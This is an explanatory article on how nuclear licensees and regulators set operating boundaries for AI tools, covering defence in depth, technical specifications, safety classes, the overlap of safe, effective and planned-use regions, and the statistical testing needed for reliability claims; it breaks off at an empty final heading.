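# Operating limits for AI in safety-critical functions of nuclear power plants

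## How a nuclear plant is kept safe, and where AI is entering it

An operating boundary for an artificial intelligence (AI) tool in a nuclear power plant is a written statement of where the plant may use the tool, for what purpose, with what authority and under what conditions, and of what happens outside those conditions. Nuclear plants have long run within similar written limits on their temperatures, pressures and equipment. When a plant leaves those limits, the licensee, the company that holds the plant's licence and is responsible for its safety, must act within a set time. Licensees have begun to use AI to search documents, plan maintenance and spot faults, and they and their regulators are working out what the equivalent limits for these tools should be.

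### Safety functions and defence in depth

A power reactor splits uranium atoms in a chain reaction and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. After the chain reaction stops, the radioactive fragments of the split atoms, called fission products, continue to decay and give off heat. In the first moments after shutdown this heat is 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power, or about 200 megawatts in a core of 3,000 megawatts. Fuel that loses its cooling can therefore melt hours after shutdown.

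The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires a plant to fulfil three safety functions in every state, running or shut down. It must control reactivity (whether the chain reaction grows, holds steady or dies away), remove heat from the reactor and the used fuel store, and confine radioactive material. Engineers break these down into narrower functions, such as preventing a sudden unwanted rise in power, and then ask what could defeat each one. A control rod moving out of the core by mistake could cause such a rise, as could fresh water diluting the neutron-absorbing boron in the coolant. The measures the IAEA lists against mistaken rod movement include a limit on how fast rods can move, monitoring of their position and a fast shutdown system.

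Plants rely on defence in depth, successive independent layers of protection that keep one failure from causing an accident. Some of the layers are physical. To reach the environment, fission products would have to escape the fuel pellets, then the metal tubes (cladding) around them, then the reactor's pressurised cooling circuit, and finally the containment building. The IAEA arranges the equipment and procedures around these barriers in five levels, shown here in one of the two numbering schemes now in use.

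| Level | Aim | Main equipment | Main operating means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Sound construction; normal control and monitoring systems | Operating limits and conditions; normal procedures |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Limitation and protection systems | Abnormal or emergency procedures |
| 3 | Control accidents before the core melts | Safety systems, such as emergency cooling | Emergency procedures |
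| 4 | Contain an accident in which the core melts | Features designed for a molten core | Severe accident guidelines |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release | Emergency response centres | Emergency plans on and off the site |

If one level fails, the next comes into play. This works only if the cause of the first failure doesn't also disable the next level, so the IAEA asks for levels that are independent "to the extent reasonably practicable". If two levels share a sensor, power supply or piece of software, a fault in it can disable both, which engineers call a common cause failure. The levels are defined without probabilities, so licensees use a probabilistic safety analysis to estimate how often chains of failures would lead to a damaged core or a radioactive release.

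### Control equipment and the protection system

Most of a plant's automatic equipment handles routine control. A typical controller keeps the water in a tank at a chosen level. It compares the measured level with the chosen one and moves a valve according to the size of the error, how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. Such equipment runs continuously, and a fault in it tends to show up as a drifting level or temperature. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a conference paper from the Halden research project in Norway, uses the term "control loop" for all the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. The loop includes the operators who run the reactor from the control room.

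The protection system, by contrast, monitors a set of measured values and acts only when one of them crosses a fixed limit. It then shuts the reactor down (a trip, or scram) and, if necessary, starts emergency cooling, so it serves both the second and the third level of defence. Because it rarely has to act, engineers judge it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed.

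Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes how one widespread design trips the reactor. A switching device on each instrument changes state when the measured value passes its set point, which operates relays in two separate sets of logic equipment, called trains. Each train checks whether enough relays have operated, typically two out of three or two out of four. If so, it sends a signal that opens a circuit breaker, cutting the power that holds up the control rods, and they fall into the core. Full insertion takes a handful of seconds, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. The guide also explains that having several sensors and channels lets technicians test the system while the reactor runs and prevents one broken sensor from shutting down a healthy plant.

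Designers keep the two kinds of equipment apart. According to Westinghouse, its *Plant Protection System* sends isolated signals to the control system, the plant's data-processing system and the main control board. The isolation prevents an electrical fault on the receiving side from travelling back. A monitoring tool connected to the data-processing system can therefore receive the protection system's readings but has no path to disturb the protection system.

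This separation goes with safety classification, which ranks functions and equipment by how much safety depends on them. The protection system is at the top and must meet the strictest rules on design and testing, while a computer that schedules painting work is at the bottom. Much equipment and many proposed uses of AI fall somewhere in between.

### Operating limits and conditions

Safety analysts show that a plant can withstand certain accidents, but their calculations assume that the coolant is below a certain temperature and flowing at a certain rate, and that pumps are ready to start. Operating limits and conditions are the legally binding values and equipment states that keep the real plant within those assumptions. The IAEA's safety guide, *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), treats setting, changing, complying with and documenting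 them as duties of the organisation that runs the plant. The United States calls them technical specifications. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, these contain the limits, the settings of automatic safety equipment, the checks that staff must make, design features and administrative controls.

The temperature of the water that cools the core is one example. If the water is too hot, its pressure too low or its flow too slow, a film of steam can form on the fuel rods. Steam carries heat away poorly, so the cladding underneath heats up fast. To prevent this, the NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a model text for plants of Westinghouse design, sets a joint limit on pressure, average coolant temperature and flow. The limit applies in Mode 1, operation at power. Staff check the temperature every 12 hours, or at an interval fixed by the plant's own surveillance programme. If it rises above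 the limit, the licensee has two hours to bring it back. If that fails, the licensee has six more hours to take the reactor down to Mode 2, which allows only a few percent of full power. The model text gives no number for the maximum temperature because each plant keeps it in a separate report on its core limits.

Other limits leave less time. While the chain reaction sustains itself, the average temperature in each coolant loop must not fall below a plant-specific value, for which the model text uses 541°F (283°C) as a placeholder. If the temperature falls below that value, the staff have 30 minutes to stop the chain reaction. Some limits concern equipment. If part of the emergency core cooling is out of service, the licensee may run the plant for up to 72 hours while it makes repairs, provided that the remaining equipment can still deliver the full flow of one train. If it cannot, the general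 rule for shutting down the plant applies at once.

Each of these entries gives a limit, the plant states in which it applies, a check at a stated interval, an action if the check fails, a deadline, and a safer state to enter if the deadline passes. The licensee and the regulator settled beforehand how serious each breach is, so a control-room operator does not have to judge that in the middle of a shift.

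The protection system also uses coolant temperature. The temperature difference between the water leaving and entering the reactor vessel is nearly proportional to core power. According to an NRC account of Westinghouse designs, the protection system trips the reactor when this difference reaches a setpoint that varies with the average coolant temperature and the pressure. Coolant temperature therefore has three safeguards that work on different timescales. Control equipment corrects it continuously, the operating limit gives people hours to respond to a departure, and the trip acts within seconds if conditions get much worse.

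### Kinds of AI model

"AI" covers techniques that have little in common from a safety engineer's point of view. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish regulator, uses the usual definitions, in which AI is the umbrella term, machine learning is the part of AI in which a program learns from data, and deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses neural networks on large amounts of data. A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these until the function's outputs fit the examples.

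A frozen model's parameters stay fixed after training. Such a model can be trained for a single task, such as checking sensors. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes a method in which engineers take a group of related measurements and train one neural network per signal, so that each signal has a predicted value. When a reading differs from its prediction, that sensor is suspect, and the monitoring system can use the predicted value instead. Researchers have applied the method to the core cooling sensors of a research reactor in Egypt. Bye observes that engineers can, to a certain extent, verify that a task-trained model always gives the same output for the same input, and can in many ways treat it like any other deterministic software.

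A frozen model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but that output can be wrong. The IAEA expects data-driven models to perform worse as conditions move away from their training data. Larger models are also harder to check. An engineer can read through a small decision tree, but testers mostly have to judge a deep network by its results because its logic is so hard to follow.

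A model that keeps learning changes its parameters during use. The IAEA describes fault-diagnosis systems of this kind, which learn from operating data and past faults and become more accurate over time. This is appealing in a plant whose equipment ages. But a test result applies to the model as it was when tested, and a month later the plant is running a somewhat different one. Periodic retraining differs because it produces a series of frozen models, and the licensee can test each one before using it.

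Large language models learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to a question or instruction. A supplier may freeze one of these too, but a person can type anything into it, and no test programme comes close to covering every possible input. The IAEA adds that licensees will nearly always start from a model that someone else has trained, so they know less about the training data and are less able to predict what the model will do. Large language models also sometimes produce fluent but false statements, commonly called hallucinations. One common remedy is to have the software first fetch relevant documents and pass them to the model with the question. Energiforsk's *On-premise AI solutions for Nordic nuclear applications* (2025), a study of tools that would run on a plant's own computers, considers this technique for document search. The technique lets the reader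 check the answer against the documents, though the model can still misread them.

Bye compares the 94 percent accuracy that AI developers might quote with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. Bye does not say whether those rates are per hour or per demand, which are quite different requirements, but the gap is so wide that the choice hardly affects the comparison.

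An agent now usually means a system that receives a goal, plans steps and carries them out through other software, generally with a language model choosing the steps. Given a report of a noisy pump, an agent might look up the pump's history, compare it with similar faults, draft a repair order and file it, whereas a language model alone would stop at the draft. How much an agent can affect therefore depends largely on which other systems it can access. Older control literature uses the word differently, and Bye applies it to a machine-learning controller that only holds the level of a tank in a chemical plant. That controller has a fixed input, a fixed output and a single task, so it has more in common with the sensor-checking networks than with agents in the current sense.

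### Where AI stands in plants

As of late 2026, nuclear plants commonly use AI for document search and maintenance but rarely for safety functions. Halden researchers were using early learning systems to check signals and calibrate instruments in the 1990s. In *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) found that any use at plants centred on applications outside the safety-related class. According to the IAEA, by September 2025 several plants had algorithms sorting staff reports of equipment problems by severity, although most proposed applications were still pilots. Bye, writing in July 2026, reports quite extensive use of language models to search and sort records of operating experience, and judges that emergency shutdown equipment does not seem ready for AI.

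There is no agreed line between those two ends. Regulators, licensees and developers who had met under the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, set out their priorities for further work in a report released by April 2026, going by the date of Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists "clarification of practical boundaries for AI applications" among those priorities, alongside standards for testing AI and ways to manage the risk that remains after testing. For any tool, somebody has to decide which plant function it may affect, what it may do there, and what takes over when conditions differ from those in which its developers tested it.

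## What an operating boundary has to state

Bye takes the phrase "operational boundaries" from a session at an NRC conference in March 2026 and applies it to whole areas of plant work, such as automatic control, emergency shutdown, the control room and maintenance. A licensee that wants to install a particular tool has to define its boundary more specifically.

### The parts of a boundary

An operating boundary states the function the tool serves, its authority, the inputs and plant states for which staff may use it, the outputs it may produce, its users, the model version and the fallback. The licensee also needs evidence for each of these. Suppose a supplier offers a tool that looks for bearing wear in the feedwater pumps, which send water to the steam generators. Its boundary might contain these entries.

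| Part | Possible entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Finds early bearing wear in the feedwater pumps | Staff try it on other pumps, where nobody has tested it |
| Authority | May notify an engineer; cannot stop a pump | A later software connection turns a notice into an automatic pump stop |
| Inputs and plant states | Listed vibration and temperature sensors; reactor at 40–100% power | The tool runs during start-up and mistakes normal vibration for wear |
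| Outputs | "No wear found", "possible wear" or "cannot judge" | The tool adds repair advice that nobody has checked |
| Users | Maintenance engineers trained on the tool | Control-room operators act on a notice within minutes |
| Model version | One numbered version with fixed settings | An update changes the answers, and the old test results no longer apply |
| Fallback | Technicians take vibration readings by hand | The tool stops and nobody is watching the pumps |

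The entries for inputs and outputs make testing possible. Bye argues that engineers can test a learned controller for its intended use if they limit its inputs and outputs.

An operating boundary has to state who will use the system, because a change of users can matter even when the software stays the same. Bye sees no regulatory concern when engineers away from the control room use a language model to sort past incident reports. If the licensee connects the same system to the control room to give live advice, Bye would treat it as an advisory system inside the control loop. Control-room operators may have minutes to check a doubtful answer, rather than the days an engineer may have.

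The model version needs its own entry because a small change can have wide effects. Engineers can usually show that a repair to one part of conventional software doesn't affect the rest. But according to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, it isn't feasible to predict how a change to the data or training process will affect a trained model. Even changing the order of the training examples can produce a significantly different model.

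Adelard expects the fallback to be a person in most cases. If a simple program could do the job reliably, the licensee would probably have installed it instead of AI. The technicians in the pump example therefore need to keep their instruments and stay in practice, even if the tool works well for years.

Each part needs a different kind of evidence. To support the entry on authority, the licensee might trace the tool's network connections and show that none of them leads to the pump controls. The entry on users needs trials with real engineers, and the one on plant states needs test results from those states. For plant states, Adelard separates the inputs on which a tool can operate from those on which it should be correct. The pump tool will return an answer for a vibration reading taken at 10 percent power, whether or not that answer is correct.

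### The safe region, the effective region and the operational envelope

Adelard, a UK consultancy, completed its report in March 2026 under a contract with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The report builds on ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), for which Adelard advised on whether existing UK regulation suited AI. The new report considers how regulation could safely allow AI in operations that affect nuclear material. ONR published it alongside Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which proposes a programme of work for the regulator. Both are advice to ONR and place no duties on licensees.

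Adelard concludes that, so far, AI components can match the reliability of conventional software only in the simplest applications. A licensee therefore has to base its safety argument mainly on the system around the AI component and know the conditions under which that argument holds. Adelard describes those conditions as three regions.

The *safe region* contains the conditions in which the plant stays safe with the tool in use. Safety analysts work it out from the plant's safety requirements and a study of its hazards. The *effective region* contains the conditions in which the tool is known to work, and the supplier establishes it through specifications and tests. The *operational envelope* contains the conditions in which the licensee expects to use the tool. Writing $S$, $E$ and $O$ for the three sets, the requirement is

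$$O \subseteq S \cap E$$

The licensee must plan to use the tool only in conditions that are safe for the plant and in which the tool works. A different group defines each of these three sets of conditions (planned use, plant safety and tool performance), so the licensee has to compare them deliberately.

UK licensees must reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable, so they have to show that the tool is a better choice than conventional equipment as well as safe. Safe outputs alone don't show this because, as Adelard points out, even a random number generator could be harmless if every output it can produce is safe.

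Suppose reactor power is the only condition that matters for the pump tool. The licensee plans to use the tool from 30 to 100 percent power. The supplier has tested it from 40 to 100 percent, and the hazard study shows that the plant stays safe with the tool in use from 20 to 100 percent. The safe and effective regions overlap from 40 to 100 percent, so the planned use between 30 and 40 percent falls outside the overlap.

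At 35 percent power, the pumps deliver less water than in any of the tests, and they may vibrate differently. The tool may still work, or it may report wear in a healthy pump or miss a failing bearing. The plant stays safe in each case, provided that the hazard study allowed for wrong answers. But the engineers cannot tell which case they are in, because a notice at 35 percent looks the same as one at 90 percent.

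The licensee can close the gap by extending the effective region or by shrinking the operational envelope. To extend the effective region, the supplier tests the tool between 30 and 40 percent. If the existing model passes, the gap is closed. If it fails and the supplier retrains it, the supplier also has to repeat the tests from 40 to 100 percent, because the retrained model is a new model.

The licensee shrinks the envelope by allowing the tool only above 40 percent power and having technicians take readings by hand below that. This adds little manual work at a plant that stays near full power for months, but more at one that changes power every day. A limit at 40 percent also leaves no margin for errors in the power reading, so 45 percent might be wiser. Testing alone would not have been enough to allow use at 15 percent, because that is outside the safe region too.

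### Why real regions have no clean edges

In practice, the pump tool's answers would depend on much more than reactor power, possibly including water temperature, flow, valve positions, bearing age and sensor condition. Ten such quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, and testing one per second would take more than 300 years. Suppliers therefore test a sample, and stating a separate range for each quantity can hide combinations that the sample missed. For example, a supplier might have tested every power level from 40 to 100 percent and every normal water temperature, but never low power together with cold water.

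Testers of conventional software can often rely on a sample of inputs because they know which values are critical and can predict how the software behaves between them. Adelard warns that both assumptions may fail for AI, and that trained models have shown defects far from any expected edge. The effective region can therefore have gaps, so the pump tool might work at 60 and 70 percent power but fail at 65.

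An AI controller can fail even under conditions like those it was trained on. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) describes a controller that steers a simulated reactor through 48-hour schedules of changing power. Its developers tested it on new schedules drawn from the same distribution as the training schedules, and some runs still violated the reactor model's operating or safety constraints. Most of the violations were fairly small, but the developers count any violation as a failure.

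The safe choices for a tool that controls equipment can be just as scattered. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to choose control-rod movements in a simulator. They describe the safe movements as a disjoint set, meaning separate patches with unsafe movements between them. Several different rod movements can produce the same change in power, and a movement halfway between two good ones may be bad. They give this as a reason for their method, but their reported results do not map the patches.

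In one study, a model trained on 100,000 examples brought the power to within 1 percent of its target in 92 percent of runs. All the runs simulated normal conditions, without sensor faults. That success rate is an average over the sampled cases, so a licensee would also need to know which conditions produced the failures in the other 8 percent to set an operating boundary.

A licensee cannot write a region full of gaps and isolated patches as a rule for staff, so it has to choose a simpler region that it believes fits inside the true one. It might define this region by a range for each of a few quantities and a list of excluded situations. Adelard says that tighter limits are easier to check but give up some of the benefit of using AI. Failures can remain even inside the tighter limits, so the licensee must still restrict the tool's authority and outputs.

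### Operating limits, training data and intended use

The plant's own operating limits apply whether or not the plant uses AI. At 35 percent power, the pump tool may be outside its boundary while the plant is running normally within all its limits. The engineers should then stop using the tool and take readings by hand, but the reactor's power does not have to change. Coolant temperature may also exceed its limit while the pump tool is working in conditions the supplier has tested. The control-room operators then have to act on the temperature, however well the tool is performing.

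An operating boundary also has to state more than the range of the training data, even though developers can read that range straight from their records. In *Model-Based Deep Transfer Learning Method to Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2022), Yao, Ge and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated faults in a lead-cooled reactor. The training data included sudden rises from full power to 120 and 150 percent. They still treated steady operation at 120 percent as a new condition and retrained part of the network on examples from it. The original training data had covered 120 percent power only in 50-second recordings of a sudden rise.

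Training data can also cover fewer operating conditions than the plant needs. *A Fault Diagnosis Framework for Pressurized Water Reactor Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) uses data from simulations at full power, although it notes that real plants adjust their power to suit the grid. It describes collecting and labeling training data for every operating condition as unrealistic. A licensee could still justify using such a tool at lower power if it tested well there, because the effective region depends on where the tool works rather than on where its training data came from.

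A supplier's statement of intended use describes a product for all its customers. It can help to establish the effective region, but the safe region depends on the hazards of a particular plant, and only the licensee can define the operational envelope. After a pilot project in 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency advised that anyone moving an AI system to a new operation or phase should assume that the existing training data is no longer adequate. They also called for a hazard analysis for each way of deploying the system. "Suitable for rotating machinery" may be a fair description of the pump tool, but a licensee can't determine from it whether the tool works on this plant's pumps at 35 percent power.

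The supplier's performance figures need the same care. High precision means that few of the tool's warnings are false. Recall is the share of worn bearings that the tool finds, and a tool with high precision can still miss most of them.

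## Which plant functions an AI tool may serve

The simplest limit on AI in a plant is a list of the functions it may serve. To write that list, a licensee needs to know how each function fits into plant operation and how much the plant's safety depends on it.

### From the automatic loop to offline work

Bye orders plant functions by how close they are to the equipment. Ordinary automatic control, such as keeping the water in a tank at the right level, is the closest. The safety loop, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, is next, followed by the control room. Maintenance, design work and the study of past incidents are outside the control loop, and Bye calls them offline.

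| Position | Possible use of AI | What the position demands |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control | A learned controller for a tank | Limited inputs and outputs, tests for the intended use, and safety systems behind it |
| Safety loop | AI alongside conventional equipment, at most | A safety claim that rests on the conventional equipment |
| Control room | Filtering alarms, suggesting diagnoses, helping with procedures | Trials of the whole system with the people who will use it |
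| Offline work | Monitoring equipment condition, searching incident reports | Time to check results, and attention to effects that reach the plant later |

For automatic control, Bye works through the three questions the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Designers can answer the first two by limiting the controller's inputs and outputs and then testing it. Backup safety systems deal with the consequences if the controller fails. The safety loop is that backup, so it has to fail much more rarely than the controller. Its designers have traditionally relied on diversity (different kinds of equipment doing the same job), analogue backups and formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. The industry has been sceptical of using even conventional digital equipment in the safety loop.

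A disturbance can set off a flood of alarms, and control-room operators often read the pattern of alarms to judge what the plant is doing. A language model might help them interpret that pattern. But operators may believe the model when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, and accuracy tests on the model alone would reveal neither problem. Bye also considers AI that runs the plant itself, bypassing the control room. That might be acceptable for a reactor deep underground in a remote place, or on the Moon, where the worst accident would harm few people. Ordinary plants will probably still need human oversight.

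Offline tools face fewer rules, because engineers have more time to check an answer.

Bye disagrees with the claim, made at the NRC conference, that AI redefines these boundaries. Bye argues that the industry should first define the boundaries, then set requirements for each according to risk, and then ask whether a given technology meets them. However, the map doesn't measure that risk. A controller for a tank of washing water and a controller for the water in a steam generator are both in the innermost loop, though their failures would have very different consequences.

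### Safety categories and classes

IEC 61226, an international standard for nuclear instrumentation and control, sorts functions into three categories by their importance to safety. Category A functions, such as tripping the reactor, play the principal role in keeping an accident from having unacceptable consequences. Category B functions complement those in category A, and category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role. Functions that contribute nothing to safety are not categorized.

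In the UK, inspectors use ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which matches categories A to C with equipment classes 1 to 3. A system must be more dependable when the hazard is larger or when no other independent system performs the same function. The same software may therefore face stricter requirements at a plant without such a system.

The United States classifies equipment differently. NRC regulations call equipment "safety-related" if the plant relies on it, during and after the accidents considered in the plant's design, to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or prevent or limit a serious radioactive release. "Important to safety" is a broader term, and the remaining equipment is "nonsafety". Muhlheim and colleagues explain that these labels help determine which rules apply to an AI tool. The tool must also meet the requirements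 for instrumentation and control systems because it runs on digital equipment.

The meaning of "safety-related" varies between sources. It is the top class in the United States, but Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* used it for categories B and C and called category A "safety-critical". ONR also distinguishes safety systems from safety-related systems, such as controls, but warns that neither name implies a particular class. If a supplier's manual includes the warning "not for safety-related use", an American engineer may conclude that the product is suitable for a category C function, while a British engineer may conclude that it is not. An operating boundary should therefore specify the category and the standard that defines it.

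### Sorting uses by consequence and autonomy

A safety class describes how much a function matters, but not how much of the work the AI does. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and its UK and US counterparts, ONR and the US NRC, sort uses by both the significance of an AI failure and the AI's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without human decisions.

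| | AI assists people who decide | AI decides, with human supervision or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: most freedom to deploy | Region 2: less time for people to step in, so the model needs more upkeep |
| **Failure could have a significant effect** | Region 3: people can check the output before anyone acts on it, and must do so thoroughly | Region 4: the AI has to work properly, or sturdier equipment has to make up for its failures |

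Region 3 might include a tool that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system. The regulators give AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as an example for region 4. People may be able to check a region 4 output in principle, but not in the time available.

The regulators offer the chart, which contains no numbers, as one way to think about risk. They state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. Approval by one regulator does not bind the other two. They don't ban AI from region 4, but they warn that its use could be very hard to justify where failure would have very serious consequences.

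Choosing the right row can be difficult because a tool can affect safety systems beyond the equipment it analyses. The regulators describe a tool that analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends dropping some of the work. Less maintenance could lead to more unnecessary turbine shutdowns, some of which would trip the reactor, so the protection system would have to act more often. A licensee that looked only at the turbine, which makes electricity and isn't a safety system, would miss this effect and might choose region 1.

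### The argument for excluding AI from the highest class

Category A functions may fail only rarely. For example, if a fault requires a reactor trip once a year and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, the plant will go through this fault without a trip about once in 10,000 years. A licensee that needs to reduce this to once in a million years has to add a second, independent system that fails no more than once in 100 demands.

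ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the lowest failure rate that a licensee can justifiably claim for any single computer-based safety system with current techniques. This limit also applies to conventional software, and ONR accepts that better software engineering might one day justify a lower figure. Where a category A function needs diverse systems and one is computer-based, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

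Without a robust justification, ONR would generally limit the reliability claim for a computer-based system to about three failures in ten demands. To claim anything better, including the capped figure, the licensee must show that the developers followed excellent practice from specification to commissioning and that an independent team has thoroughly examined the finished system.

No accepted method yields such a figure for an AI component. Reviewers of conventional software can trace a requirement through the design into the code, and can catch errors from one stage of development at the next. Adelard points out that they can't trace requirements this way through a trained neural network, because nobody can match a requirement to particular parameters inside it. Independent assessors therefore have to rely mostly on testing. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*,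 judge that formally verifying deep networks with many parameters is not practical.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies, states that its requirements for safety systems remain applicable to AI, so a licensee can't avoid them by arguing that the technology is new. It also says that assessors cannot judge safety software by checking the end product alone.

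If both premises hold, a licensee cannot base a category A claim on an AI component. Even if the model fails less than once in a million demands, the licensee would have no accepted way to show it.

### How much testing the figure requires

A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input, so it may seem odd to give it a probability of failure. The randomness comes from the plant, which presents some inputs more often than others. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the probability as a sum over all possible inputs $x$:

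$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x I(x)\,P(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the chance that input $x$ occurs, and $I(x)$ is 1 if the model answers it wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly.

Testers can estimate this probability by presenting the system with random demands and counting the failures. If the true probability of failure is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that $p$ is no higher than a target $p_0$, the testers need a run so long that a system exactly at the target would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing it:

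$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}$$

ONR asks for conservative estimates at 95 to 99 percent confidence, which leads to these numbers of tests without a single failure:

| Target | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
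| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |

A plant that needs the function once a year would take 30,000 years to produce the required demands, so the testers have to simulate them. At ten minutes per simulation, 30,000 tests would take one simulator about seven months, and 300,000 would take nearly six years. If one of the 30,000 tests fails and the testers keep the same model, the total required rises to about 47,000. If the developers retrain the model to fix the fault, the testers have to start again from zero.

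With several simulators running at once, 30,000 tests are practical. Making the demands representative is harder. The testers have to draw them independently from the same mix of situations that the real plant will produce, including worn sensors, noisy signals and several faults at once. They also need to know the right response to each demand. The result holds only while the model, the equipment around it and the plant's mix of demands stay the same.

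A small error in the mix of test demands can greatly change the estimated failure probability. For example, a model might fail only when a certain valve sticks during a loss of cooling. If this combination makes up 1 in 20,000 test demands, the model's failure probability in the tests is 0.00005, which is within the target of 0.0001. If it makes up 1 in 1,000 demands at the real plant, the same model's failure probability there is 0.001, ten times the target.

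Adelard gives reasons to expect such errors. Real records contain few accidents, and even detailed simulators simplify the plant. Developers often split one dataset into training and test sets, so a situation missing from one is likely to be missing from the other.

ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but only to support a case that rests mainly on how the developers designed and checked the software. A research review published by ONR concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately, including for conventional software. The premise that methods are missing is therefore strongest for models with complex inputs, such as images or hundreds of plant signals. It is weaker for a small frozen model with a few numerical inputs and a trustworthy simulator, where testing might support a modest claim.

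### Newer ways to put a number on AI

Pai's method works in the opposite direction, from the safety target to the performance the neural network must achieve. Pai's example is an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows missed signs to cause a failure in 4 of 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, partly because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. From this, Pai derives how often the network may miss the sign in a single image.

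Combining images allows the network to be much less accurate on each one. If the system requires six detections in 12 images, a threshold chosen here only for illustration, a network that misses the sign in 12 percent of single images would cause the system to miss it only about 1.6 times in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but rain on the camera could spoil all 12 images at once.

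The method gives developers a target, but they still need evidence that their network meets it. A reactor trip is also much more demanding than the function Pai chose, whose failure has only minor effects because the pilots are watching for the signs themselves.

Another approach builds confidence gradually from a system's record of safe operation. Winther and Fredriksen accept that such strategies help to some extent, but expect statistical evidence to be of limited value for assuring AI. Some models output a confidence value with each answer. Adelard advises against using these values in reliability calculations, because little evidence shows how they relate to the chance of a correct answer. For category A functions, Pai's method does not close the reliability gap Adelard sees between AI and conventional software.

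### Relying on the equipment around the AI

Winther and Fredriksen reply that a system containing AI can be safe even if nobody can show that the AI itself is safe. In their example, a car's AI adjusts its speed to the traffic, while radar and a few simple rules prevent collisions, so the safety claim depends on the radar and the rules. In a nuclear plant, an AI controller could run a process while an independent protection system can shut it down. The licensee would then have to show that the AI cannot interfere with the protection system, which is a familiar task for control engineers. By this argument, even a model that keeps learning could be acceptable, because the safety claim doesn't depend on its answers.

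They also argue that insisting on safe AI may reduce the performance that made a model attractive, because developers have to simplify the model or restrict what it can learn to make it easy to assure.

That performance may include safety gains. AI may detect a developing fault early enough for staff to correct it before the protection system has to act. It could also reduce temperature swings when the reactor changes power, or alert a control-room operator whose decision differs from its own. Adelard also points to tasks that expose workers to radiation. CNSC, ONR and US NRC describe AI taking over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed enclosure with built-in gloves for handling radioactive material. The risk that the AI damages the enclosure may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers avoid. Banning AI outright would mean giving up such gains without weighing them.

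The reply is persuasive where independent protection exists. It doesn't justify letting AI decide whether to trip the reactor, and Winther and Fredriksen recommend designs that need as little trust in the AI as possible. But they go a little too far when they describe the remaining problem as often one of reliability rather than safety. If an erratic controller raises demands on the protection system from one a year to five, and the system fails once in 10,000 demands, the expected interval between unprotected faults falls from 10,000 years to 2,000. Their design addresses this with a monitor that returns control to the old controller before a trip becomes necessary.

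A licensee can also benefit from an AI tool without claiming credit for it in the safety case. If it does claim credit, it has to prove the claim, and adding more tools doesn't remove that requirement. ONR warns inspectors about safety cases that multiply several small claims for low-integrity systems, because the systems' software may fail together. For all such systems in one chain of events, it expects a combined claim no better than about one failure in ten demands.

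These considerations favour limiting the claims made for the AI tool rather than banning the technology. The operating boundary would state that no category A function may depend on the tool's output. The licensee could still install, for example, a diagnostic tool that reads the protection system's records but cannot affect a trip. Adelard would accept such a use only after a very careful demonstration of independence, which has to cover what staff might do after reading the diagnosis.

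### Uses that are hard to place

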